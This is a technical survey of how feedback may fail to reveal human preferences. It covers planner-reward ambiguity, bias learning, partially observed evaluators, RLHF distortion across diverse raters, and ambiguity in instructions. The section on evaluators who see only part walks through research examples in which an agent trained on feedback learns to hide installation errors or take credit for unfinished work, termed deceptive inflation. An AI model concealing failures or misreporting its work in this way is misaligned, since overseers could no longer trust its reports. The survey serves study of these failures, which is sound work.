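*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks, and still misses the deadline. This behaviour fits at least two explanations. The obvious one is that the student wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work, but the student could also have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

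### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as two unknown parts. The *reward* R is what the person wants. The *planner* p is a function that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) is the policy the person follows. They assume that the learner already knows this policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

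Every reward belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. The table gives four compatible pairs for a person in the discussion example who always posts reminders.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the return | The original reward | Wants calm discussions and knows how to get them |
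| Minimises the return | The original reward with all signs reversed | Wants heated discussions and always does the wrong thing |
| Maximises the next reward only | 1 for each reminder | Likes posting reminders for their own sake |
| Always posts reminders | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts from habit |

The second row is an instance of a general rule. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of a reward and then plans as p does. The two reversals cancel:

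(−p)(−R) = p(R).

The two reversals cancel in every environment, so watching the person in another one doesn't help. Demonstrations from the new platform in the previous section could have ruled out the reminder reward, but the reversed pair would still have fitted them.

This sets a lower bound on the worst-case regret of any system that acts on the person's behalf. From a calm start, the best policy under the original reward has a return of 4 and the worst, never posting a reminder, has a return of 2. A system with a return of J under the original reward has a regret of 4 − J if that reward is correct and J − 2 if the reversed one is. These add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result from 2017, which says that any policy's regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret possible.

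### Simple explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in three steps that preferring simple explanations does not help exclude the reversed pair, even though that pair seems perverse. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the person's policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the pair. Conversely, a few extra instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that always follows the policy and a reward of zero. Suppose the shortest program for the policy has 1,000,000 bits and each conversion adds at most 100. Then every compatible pair needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100.

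This is true even if the shortest description of human behaviour includes people's real motives and biases. The degenerate planner can contain that whole description as its method of predicting what the person will do, while the reward assigned to the person stays at zero.

Second, the intended pair and its reversal have nearly the same length, because reversing the signs or reversing them back takes only a short instruction.

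The last step, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove, is the claim that the intended pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. An acceptable account of a person has to specify how far they fall short of their own goals in every situation. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the account would have to quantify this effect, which is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, so behaviour alone does not settle how much of it to count as error. If the claim is false, the intended pair could be about as short as the degenerate ones, but never much shorter.

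One objection is that "nearly" and "much" hide a constant that can matter. A learner that prefers simplicity typically halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so if the intended pair were 20 bits shorter than its reversal, it would be about a million times as probable. The size of the constant depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some contrived language the intended pair would have the shortest description. But designing that language would require already knowing the intended pair. In ordinary languages, "maximise" and "minimise" are about equally long, and the person's behaviour does not determine which pair has the shorter description.

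Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours one that looks only one step ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that degenerate pairs stay competitive when the measure includes running time.

### Normative assumptions

Selecting the intended pair therefore requires something besides behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a *normative assumption*, which is a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as a roughly rational way to pursue it. Observation alone cannot establish such a belief. One example, "People usually act in ways that help them get what they want", excludes the reversed pair. People often agree about who is behaving irrationally, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

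Asking people what they want does not by itself resolve the ambiguity, because speech is also behaviour and the reversed pair can explain it. A person who wanted heated discussions and always did the wrong thing would tell the designer that they wanted calm ones. Statements count as evidence only if people mostly report their wants correctly, which is another normative assumption, reasonable but not exactly true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions can change what people say about their values.

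Knowing how a person reaches a decision provides a different kind of evidence, which the policy does not contain. In one of the paper's examples, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet from a very confident opponent. She may want to win the money or to flatter the opponent by losing to him. She wants the money if she works out her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, and she wants to lose if she judges them from the opponent's confidence and calls when they are bad. Both procedures lead to the same call, but someone who could see which one she used would know her goal. To find this out from her brain, one would first have to know which activity represents her chance of winning.

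### Learning biases from known goals

Biases might also be learnable from tasks in which the person's goal is known. Shah and colleagues tested this in small mazes with twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator. These were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards, with and without noise in their choices. A neural network learned how the demonstrators planned from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. They compared this method with other assumptions by planning with the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plans obtained.

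| Assumption about the demonstrators | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Their goals are known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| They are close to optimal, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| They are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| They are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| None of these | 2.6% |

The last row is what Armstrong and Mindermann's argument predicts. Without a normative assumption, the network learned a planner and a reward that fitted the behaviour, but the reward was almost useless. Yet when the maze walls moved, this network predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 62.0% for the network trained with known goals. Predicting accurately what someone will do is therefore poor evidence that a learner has learned what they want.

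The experiment shows that biases can be learned given the right assumptions. Someone must tell the learner the person's goals in some tasks, and the person must plan the same way in tasks where the learner doesn't know the goal. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different shortcuts in different tasks. Learning the planner also reduced performance. For optimal demonstrators, an exact model of their planning achieved 98.1% of the maximum, while the network that learned from known goals achieved 86.9%.

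A bias can even be helpful if the planner is known. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever their values. An optimist risks the hole to reach the reward they value more, so only the optimist's choice shows which reward that is.

### Evaluators who see only part

A perfectly rational evaluator can still give misleading feedback if part of the behaviour is hidden. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see a record of what a system did, such as a log file, but not the full history. Several histories may produce the same record. The evaluator has a belief B(s | o), the probability that history s lies behind record o, and values the record at the average return of those histories:

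value of record o = the sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s),

where G(s) is the true return of history s. The evaluator then compares records with Boltzmann noise, so unlimited comparisons reveal the value of every record up to a shared constant.

Standard training from human feedback assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns how good a history looks and rewards the system for looking good. Lang and colleagues prove that if no truly optimal policy looks as good as the best-looking policy, the result is at least one of two failures. In *deceptive inflation*, the system improves its apparent performance by making the evaluator overestimate its true performance more. In *overjustification*, the system gives up some true return so that the evaluator underestimates its performance less.

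A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can correct for them, but it still cannot distinguish two return functions if their expected difference under those beliefs is the same for every record. The paper's two examples show when this matters.

### Hiding failures

In the first example, a software agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the card. The return is 11 if the installation works, 1 if the agent doesn't try, −4 if it fails and the log shows the error, and −5 if it fails and the agent hides the error. The installation works half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried, so the evaluator estimates the return as −2, the average of −5 and 1.

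| Policy | True average return | Average return as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |
| Don't try | 1 | −2 |

Standard training selects the policy that hides errors. It would select honest logging only if the evaluator thought the probability of a hidden failure was above 5/6.

An evaluator can be too suspicious. If the installation worked only 10% of the time, the agent should not try it. But an evaluator who was 90% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure would value that log at −4.4, while trying openly has an average return of −2.5. Because not trying leaves a silent log, it would score lower than trying, and standard training would make the agent attempt an installation that will probably fail.

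Knowing the evaluator's beliefs does not fully solve the problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the feedback determines only an average of the returns in these two cases. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, a return of 11 in each case fits the feedback, but so does a return of 1 with honest logging and 21 with hiding. With the second set of returns, the policy that hides errors is worth 8 on average and honest logging −1.5. The gap can be arbitrarily large, so the possible regret has no limit.

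When Lang and colleagues simulated the case in the table, a learner with the correct belief model still learned to hide errors. In the case with the 10% success rate, it correctly learned not to try, but the researchers attribute this to luck because the feedback was ambiguous there too.

### Paying to reveal information

In the second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log shows errors but not successes. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces a long log that the evaluator dislikes. The return is 6 for a silent success, 5 for a success with detailed logging, 1 for stopping after Python and 0 for a failure. The installation again works half the time.

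When only Python appears in the log, the agent may have succeeded silently or stopped. The table shows how the policies look to an evaluator who trusts the agent and thinks a silent success is 90% likely, and to one who distrusts the agent and thinks it is 10% likely.

| Policy | True average return | As it looks to a trusting evaluator | As it looks to a distrustful evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
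| Install with default logging | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Install with detailed logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stop after Python | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Standard training does not select the best policy with either evaluator. With the trusting evaluator, the agent learns to stop and take credit for work it hasn't done, while with the distrustful one it learns to spend effort on proof that the evaluator would rather not read.

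Here a correct belief model removes the ambiguity completely. Only the silent log has two possible histories, and the learner can work out the return of one of them from other logs. The return for doing nothing is set to 0. Trying to install NumPy without Python always fails visibly and has a return of −1, so a failed attempt lowers the return by 1 compared with stopping. Installing Python and then failing to install NumPy has a return of 0, so stopping after Python must have a return of 1. The trusting evaluator values the silent log at 5.5, which is 0.9 times the return of a silent success plus 0.1 times 1. The return of a silent success is therefore (5.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 6.

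The calculation relies on the assumption that a return is a sum of rewards for individual states, so a failure lowers the return by the same amount with or without Python. In the simulations, the learner with the correct belief model found the best policy for both evaluators.

Beliefs are never known exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that, without ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportional error in the inferred returns. The factor of proportionality can be large. If the learner assumed that the trusting evaluator was 80% sure of a silent success, it would infer a return of 6.6 instead of 6. But if the evaluator was only 2% sure and the learner assumed 1%, it would infer 11. This is another case of weak identification, because the silent log then contains almost no information about silent successes.

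### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw, rather than assigning probabilities to every possible history of a computer, which no real evaluator does. The true return is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The evaluator's rating uses the same values, but weights them by how strongly the evaluator believes each feature to be present.

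One proposal is to interpret feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounted for this mistake could treat the approval as evidence that people value grasping.

If the beliefs are known, each rating gives a linear equation in the unknown values. Lang and Forré give an example with children's stories that have four features. A child rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4.

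| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The only solution is −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for a non-linear plot, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Without the third story, the ratings would not determine the value of scariness. Outside knowledge could replace the missing rating, for instance if we knew that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

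In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believes they have seen. The evaluator need not be right about every case. Suppose an evaluator rates a valid piece of code 1 because they overlooked a security flaw, and rates another valid piece −4 because they noticed a flaw of the same kind. A learner that knows what the evaluator noticed can infer that the flaw is worth −5 and lower the first rating from 1 to −4. But if the evaluator never notices such flaws, no number of ratings will reveal their value, and a reward that favours insecure code would fit the feedback as well as one that penalises it.

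The designer still needs to know what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the true one if it can express every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. The broader model may leave more ambiguity, but if it leaves none, it gives the right answer. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, and using an earlier, less capable version of that AI model to imitate the evaluator's blind spots. They did not test this proposal, and they call imitating beliefs its most speculative part.

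### When the model of the person is wrong

If the model of the person is correct, ambiguous feedback leaves the true reward in the identified set, along with others. A wrong model can exclude the true reward. Standard training in the CUDA example excludes it by treating the apparent returns as the true ones. The apparent returns reproduce every comparison the evaluator makes, so the designer would see no poor fit, and more comparisons would only make the learner more confident in the apparent returns.

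Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study errors of this kind in learning from demonstrations. They focus on the field's three most common models of behaviour, including the Boltzmann-rational model. When that model is correct, the learned reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, so any error in the ranking must come from a wrong model. They measure this error on a scale where 0 means the same ranking, 0.5 means the two rewards are roughly unrelated, and 1 means the opposite ranking.

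| What the learner gets wrong | Error in the ranking |
|---|---|
| How noisily the demonstrator chooses (β) | 0 |
| The demonstrator's discount rate, by any amount | No guarantee below 0.5 |
| How the environment responds to actions, by any amount | No guarantee below 0.5 |
| The demonstrator's policy, by any small amount | No guarantee below 1 |

The example in the discussion shows how a tiny error in the discount rate can be harmful. If the demonstrator discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.5 per step but the learner assumes 0.49, the following reward fits the demonstrations perfectly.

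| | Remind | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | −99 |
| Heated | 200 | 101 |

In both states, posting a reminder is better than ignoring the discussion by 1 with a discount factor of 0.49, as the demonstrations imply, but worse by 1 with the correct factor of 0.5. A moderator that maximised this reward with the correct factor would never post a reminder. The cause is potential shaping, which cancels out only if the learner uses the right discount factor. Here the shaping is so large that an error of 0.01 in the factor outweighs everything the demonstrator cares about.

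This happens only if the false reward is extreme. If the designer knew that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 could not reverse the policy. Skalse and Abate therefore suggest restricting the possible rewards, although a restriction that excludes the true reward would cause a new error.

Small errors in the observed policy matter most when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. With β = 1, someone who prefers reminders by 0.01 posts one 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference posts one 49.75% of the time. Half a percentage point of error in the data is enough to make one look like the other. Fixing the overall size of the reward does not solve this, because nearly all of a large reward can be shaping, which does not affect choices.

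These are worst-case results, in which a single bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. They do not show how often a wrong model does serious harm. In the maze simulations by Shah and colleagues, the harm depended on how the model was wrong. When demonstrators chose noisily but had no other bias, a learner that assumed they were perfectly rational obtained only 8.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 90.7% for one that assumed noisy rationality. When demonstrators were short-sighted but not noisy, a learner that wrongly assumed perfect rationality still obtained 82.8%, about as much as one that learned the bias from known goals. Shah and colleagues suspect that this assumption works for demonstrators without noise because they often end up at the best location anyway, and a learner that knows this location can plan its own route there.

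## Rankings from people who disagree

Feedback can leave the target open when people want different things, even if each of them is well informed and knows what they want. Developers of language models usually collect comparisons from many people and train a single model on all of them. A natural target for that model is the average benefit to the population. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how close a developer can get to this target with one comparison from each person.

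### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose that each person assigns every answer a utility u between 0 and 1. The *Bradley–Terry model* is the Boltzmann model of comparisons with these utilities in place of returns, so a person picks answer x over answer y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

A higher β again means more reliable choices. When β is about 4.6, people pick the better of two answers 61% of the time if the answers differ in value by 0.1, 91% if they differ by 0.5 and 99% if they differ by 1.

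A gap of 0.1 raises the probability 11 points above an even split. A gap of 1 is ten times as large but raises it 49 points, only 4.3 times as much. Strong preferences therefore influence the results less than their size would justify. If one person answered often enough, their noisy choices would reveal the size of each gap, but here each person answers once, and the developer sees only how often each answer wins across the population.

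Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by *distortion*. They divide the best average utility achievable when everyone's utilities are known by the average utility a method achieves from unlimited comparisons. The method's distortion is this ratio for the population where it is largest, and a distortion of 1 means no loss.

### A minority that the comparisons hide

The table describes a population with β = 4.6 in which a minority cares a lot about x and everyone else slightly prefers y.

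| Group | Share of people | Utility of x | Utility of y | Chance of picking x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 18.7% | 1 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Majority | 81.3% | 0 | 0.1 | 38.7% |
| Everyone, on average | 100% | 0.187 | 0.081 | 50.0% |

Each option wins half of the comparisons, although x has 2.3 times the average utility of y. If we swap the names, we get a second population in which y is better but the data are the same, so no method can guarantee a higher average utility than a random pick does. A random pick has an average utility of 0.134, and the better option has 1.4 times that.

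The loss is larger if there are many options like y and only one x. People are indifferent between the options like y, so every pair splits evenly and the data look the same whichever option is x. With m options, any method must give at least one of them a chance of 1/m or less, and that option may be x. The ratio is then at least 2.0 with ten options and 2.28 with a hundred, and this minimum approaches 2.31 as more are added.

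Gölz and colleagues use this construction in their proof and let the majority's preference become ever weaker. If the majority values y at 0.01 instead of 0.1, a minority of 2.3% is enough to make every comparison even. In the limit, the ratio is

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.35 for β = 4.6. No method can guarantee a lower distortion for every number of options. For large β the formula is close to β/2, so the floor rises as people choose more reliably. At β = 20 it is 10, because people then pick the better option 98% of the time if the gap is 0.2, and hardly more often if it is 1.

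The comparisons exclude some populations, so the channel is not target-blind. Gölz and colleagues prove that if two options split their comparisons evenly, their average utilities differ by at most the same factor of 2.35. With β = 4.6, an option that wins more than about 62% of its comparisons with another must have the higher average utility. At lower win rates, a minority with strong feelings could give the other option the higher average.

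### Loss from the data and loss from the method

Some methods lose more than they have to, given the data. Standard preference training (reinforcement learning from human feedback) fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons, as if a single person had made them. It then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, the average rate at which an answer beats the others.

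Standard training can select the wrong answer even when a majority prefers the best answer to each alternative. Suppose that people always pick what they prefer. For 60% of them, A is worth 1, B is worth 0.1 and C is worth 0. For the other 40%, B is worth 0.2, C is worth 0.1 and A is worth 0. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 70%. Standard training therefore selects B, although B's average utility is 0.14 and A's is 0.6.

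*Nash learning from human feedback* instead uses the win rates directly, looking for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. In this example it selects A. In the minority example no mixture beats any other, so Nash learning may do no better than a random pick.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning equals the floor. The chosen mixture wins at least half of its comparisons with the best possible mixture, so it can be worse on average by at most a factor of 2.35. The table gives the worst-case ratios for β = 4.6 where the theorems provide them.

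| Setting | Floor for all methods | Nash learning | Standard preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may give any answer | 2.35 | 2.35 | Between 3.15 and 5.51 |
| The model must stay close to an existing one | 2.35 | 2.35 | Grows exponentially with β |
| As above, and developers do not draw the two answers in a pair independently | 2.35 | 2.35 | No limit |

Any amount above 2.35 in the last column is due to the method. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that does not train a separate reward model, has the same distortion as standard training in this analysis.

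Developers usually keep the trained model close to an existing one, so the second row matters in practice. Suppose the existing model explains things in summaries or poems and almost never writes an essay. Suppose also that β = 4.6, and that 96% of people value an essay at 1, a summary at 0.2 and a poem at 0, while the other 4% value a poem at 1 and the other two at 0. If essays appear in the comparisons a hundred times as often as summaries or poems, the scores of summaries and poems depend mostly on how often each beats an essay. Poems win 4.9% of the time, mostly because the 4% prefer them, and summaries win 4.4%. Training therefore moves the model towards poems, whose average utility is 0.04, and away from summaries, whose average is 0.19. People choose the summary 69% of the time when they compare the two directly, but these comparisons are too rare to affect the scores much. Nash learning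 would use the direct comparisons and choose summaries.

### Hidden context

Disagreement between people is one source of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the learned reward. They list three others: raters may have information the system lacks, developers may combine ratings given under different instructions, and people make mistakes.

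In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps most users but seriously harms those who need the money. A user's income affects which responses they prefer, but the training data do not record it.

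Except with some unusual distributions, standard training does rank answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because opinions about the grant vary more than opinions about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that every method that learns from comparisons alone ranks average utilities wrongly for some population, even if people never make mistakes and the data is unlimited.

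Their own method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two sets without marking which was which. A developer can tell from a drop like this that something is missing from the data. The method would not help in the minority example, where it would receive the same even splits as any other method.

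Scoring each answer by the low end of its estimated range can also make a model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The best version of low-end scoring reduced this to 13%, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

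### Other targets

Average utility is a debatable target. In the minority example, 81% of people prefer y, so someone who thinks the majority should decide would choose y. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. To average utilities, one must also assume that a utility of 1 is the same benefit for everyone.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both answers average 2, but multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them favours the first, because an equal split of the same total gives a larger product.

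Changing the target, however, does not remove the ambiguity. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views, so it cannot guide a choice that depends on equality. It also does not identify what most people prefer. In the minority example 81% prefer y, and in the swapped population 81% prefer x, but both produce the same data. A developer who made the win rate the target because the data identify it would be replacing the quantity that matters with one that is easy to identify, which Manski objects to.

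### Losses in practice

Real populations may lose much less than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities, simulated one comparison per person and checked six overlapping groups, such as people who work from home. With β = 4, the ratio for the worst-off group averaged 1.27 under Nash learning and 1.09 under their own method, which uses each person's group memberships and can serve different coffees to people in different groups. The worst-case bound at this β is 2.07.

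The experiment is a mild test because the researchers held every method, and the benchmark, close to an even mixture of the four coffees, which keeps the ratios low. Serving coffees at random had a ratio of only 1.12 for the worst-off group, which was better than Nash learning's ratio.

Knowing people's groups helps most when the groups predict what their members want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if a group's members share a favourite answer and the method is free to choose it, the distortion for that group approaches 1 as data accumulate. If a developer in the minority example knew who belonged to the minority, they could serve x to those people and y to the rest. This would give an average utility of 0.269, compared with 0.187 from serving x to everyone. But if the groups are unrelated to people's preferences, the floor remains.

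### More information from each person

Asking each person the same question several times can also reveal the minority, provided that each person's answers are independent given their utilities. Two answers are not enough, because in the minority example 30.5% of people would pick x both times and 30.5% would pick y both times, so x and y would still look the same. With three answers, 23% of people would always pick x and 19% would always pick y, because the minority almost never changes its answer. Those who do change their answers pick y more often, with 35% of people picking x once and 23% picking it twice. A developer who used all four shares, and knew that the population was either this one or its mirror image, could identify x with about 98% reliability from about 130 people.

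Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many answers per person are enough in general. Let p be a person's chance of picking x. With d answers per person, the data depend only on the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. For any d, they construct two populations that have the same averages but differ in which option is better, so a fixed number of answers per person leaves some ambiguity even with unlimited people. The largest difference in average utility that can stay hidden shrinks exponentially with d, so the number of answers per person needed to detect a difference of ε grows only in proportion to log(1/ε).

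Most people need to answer only once or twice. One method randomly chooses how many answers to use from each person and gives more weight to the rare long series of answers. In a simulation with five options, it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average.

Independence is a strong assumption, since people may remember their earlier answers. Gölz and colleagues allow for the possibility that a person repeats the same answer every time, in which case asking again gives no new information. Existing data also contain few answers per person. Aiyer and Shao point out that Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user.

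If people compare several different pairs instead, Gölz and colleagues prove that the 2.35 floor still applies to any method that gives an option at most a 1/m chance of being chosen when that option loses to every other option by majority. Most respected voting rules meet this condition. Making the options like y very slightly more valuable causes x to lose to every other option by majority, and these rules then reject x even though it has the highest average utility. Methods without this restriction may do better. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can identify the whole mix of preferences in a population if utilities depend in a simple way on known features of the answers.

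Asking people to rate how strongly they favor each option addresses the problem most directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to people's utilities, instead of their comparisons, recovers the average utility even when the context is hidden. In the minority example, averaging honest ratings from about 70 people would put x ahead with about 98% reliability, even if the developer knew nothing else about the population. But the ratings have to mean the same thing for everyone. If the majority rated y at 0.3 when its benefit to them was only 0.1, y would average 0.24 and come out ahead of x.

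## Written instructions with several readings

A developer can also write down what they want and have a language model apply the instruction. In the moderation example, the instruction had two readings that differed on 20% of comments, which was an invented figure. Anahtarci proposes estimating the figure for a real instruction from a language model's uncertainty about how to apply it.

### From an instruction to a floor

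The method starts with a fixed model and a fixed prompt. For each comment, the model gives every label a probability, and a label is *admissible* if its probability is at least a threshold τ. With τ = 0.20, both labels are admissible if the model gives "toxic" a probability of 70%, but only "toxic" is admissible at 90%.

The candidate targets are all the labellings that give each comment one of its admissible labels. One always uses the model's most probable label, and another uses the second most probable label wherever that is admissible. These two differ on every comment with at least two admissible labels, so their disagreement mass D is the share of such comments, called the *overlap*. If the channel is target-blind, half the overlap is an error floor by the D/2 theorem.

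Nobody needs to know the right labels to measure the overlap, so a sample of unlabelled comments is enough. The sample may happen to contain too many ambiguous comments, so Anahtarci subtracts a margin. For N comments and 90% confidence,

margin = √(ln 20 / (2N))

certified floor = ½ × (overlap − margin),

or zero if this is negative. A sample with an overlap of 20% would give a certified floor of 3.9% with 100 comments, 8.1% with 1,000 and 9.4% with 10,000.

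### An audit of a small model

Anahtarci applied the method to Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, using 100 borderline comments generated by a program. He read the probabilities of the label words directly from the model and rescaled them to add up to 1. At τ = 0.20, the overlap was 0.29 and the margin was 0.122, which gives a floor of 0.084, so no learner that gets its labels from a target-blind channel can guarantee an error below 8.4% across all the candidate targets.

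The table gives the floor for each threshold he tried, with the overlap that it implies.

| Threshold τ | Overlap | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45% | 16.4% |
| 0.15 | 35% | 11.4% |
| 0.20 | 29% | 8.4% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 5.9% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 3.9% |
| 0.40 | At most 12% | 0 |

The choice of threshold would matter little if comments fell into two clear groups. Anahtarci built an artificial population in which 40% of cases have two labels with a probability of 0.45 each and the rest have one clear favourite. Its floor stays at 0.19 for every threshold between 0.12 and 0.44. Qwen's probabilities don't separate this clearly, and the floor falls by three quarters as the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Anahtarci fixed the list of thresholds before running the model, so he couldn't pick a flattering one afterwards. But the 8.4% figure still depends on the convention that a label is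 a serious option if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.2.

### What a floor of zero means

Two control tasks with exact rules had a certified floor of zero, as they should. A paraphrase of the moderation prompt also had a floor of zero, but this was because Qwen put nearly all the probability on one label. Its average entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, was 0.087 with the paraphrase, about that of a 98–2 split, and 0.291 with the first wording, closer to a 91–9 split. When Anahtarci sampled the model's answers in a separate run, the paraphrase produced the same label for every comment.

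A model that gives every borderline comment the same label looks certain, but its consistency doesn't make the instruction clearer. Rewording the prompt also leaves the question of sarcasm open if the designer hasn't decided how to label it.

A zero can also result from too little data. With 100 comments, the method cannot detect an overlap below about 12%. It needs far more data if the model's provider does not reveal probabilities, because the auditor then has to estimate them by asking for the same label many times. Anahtarci drew three answers per comment and calculates that certifying a positive floor would have required about 877.

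### Two coherent policies

The candidate targets in the audit include labellings that switch between readings from one comment to the next. Anahtarci therefore checked whether the floor also holds for two coherent policies. The narrow policy removes only explicit threats, slurs and targeted abuse, while the broad one removes anything likely to escalate personal harm, including veiled harassment. He had Qwen label another 100 comments under each policy.

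The original floor also applies to the two policies if each almost always picks a label that was admissible under the original prompt. The narrow policy picked an inadmissible label on 24% of comments and the broad one on 36%. Allowing for sampling error, the bound on these violations is 0.49, so the floor for the two policies could differ from the original by up to 49 percentage points. Since a floor for two targets can never exceed 50%, the original floor gives almost no information about theirs.

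The policies have a high floor even though the check failed. They disagreed on 76% of the comments, and the D/2 theorem applies to any two targets, whether or not the model rates them admissible. Subtracting the same margin of 0.122 from the 76% and halving the result gives a floor of about 32%, nearly four times the certified one. So the model's hesitation greatly understated how far two reasonable policies can differ. The 32% is specific to Qwen's application of the policies and to comments that Anahtarci chose because they were borderline. Nobody checked whether people would apply the policies in the same way.

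The audit therefore measures one model's uncertainty under one prompt on one set of comments, not what the instruction's author meant or whether people would disagree about the instruction.

### When people find several answers reasonable

Anahtarci's exact formula, which uses the number of admissible answers in each case, also works with human answers in place of a model's probabilities. For the two parts of ChaosNLI, it gave floors of 26.3% and 38.6%, and the certified floors are 24.5% and 36.6% after allowing for sampling error. Both certified floors are higher than Qwen's 8.4%, but the tasks differ, and ChaosNLI was designed to study persistent disagreement.

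These counts do not show which raters would also have accepted another answer. Guerdan and colleagues call the existence of several reasonable answers "rating indeterminacy". They show that it can mislead a developer who chooses an automated judge by how often it agrees with people.

Suppose that 60% of raters think a comment could reasonably be called either toxic or safe, and the other 40% accept only "safe". If raters who accept both labels always pick "safe", all the recorded answers are "safe", and a judge that answers "safe" agrees perfectly with the raters. But if the platform wants to hide comments that most people think could reasonably be called toxic, it should hide this one, so answering "safe" is the wrong decision. The problem is worst when people and models resolve the same uncertainty differently.

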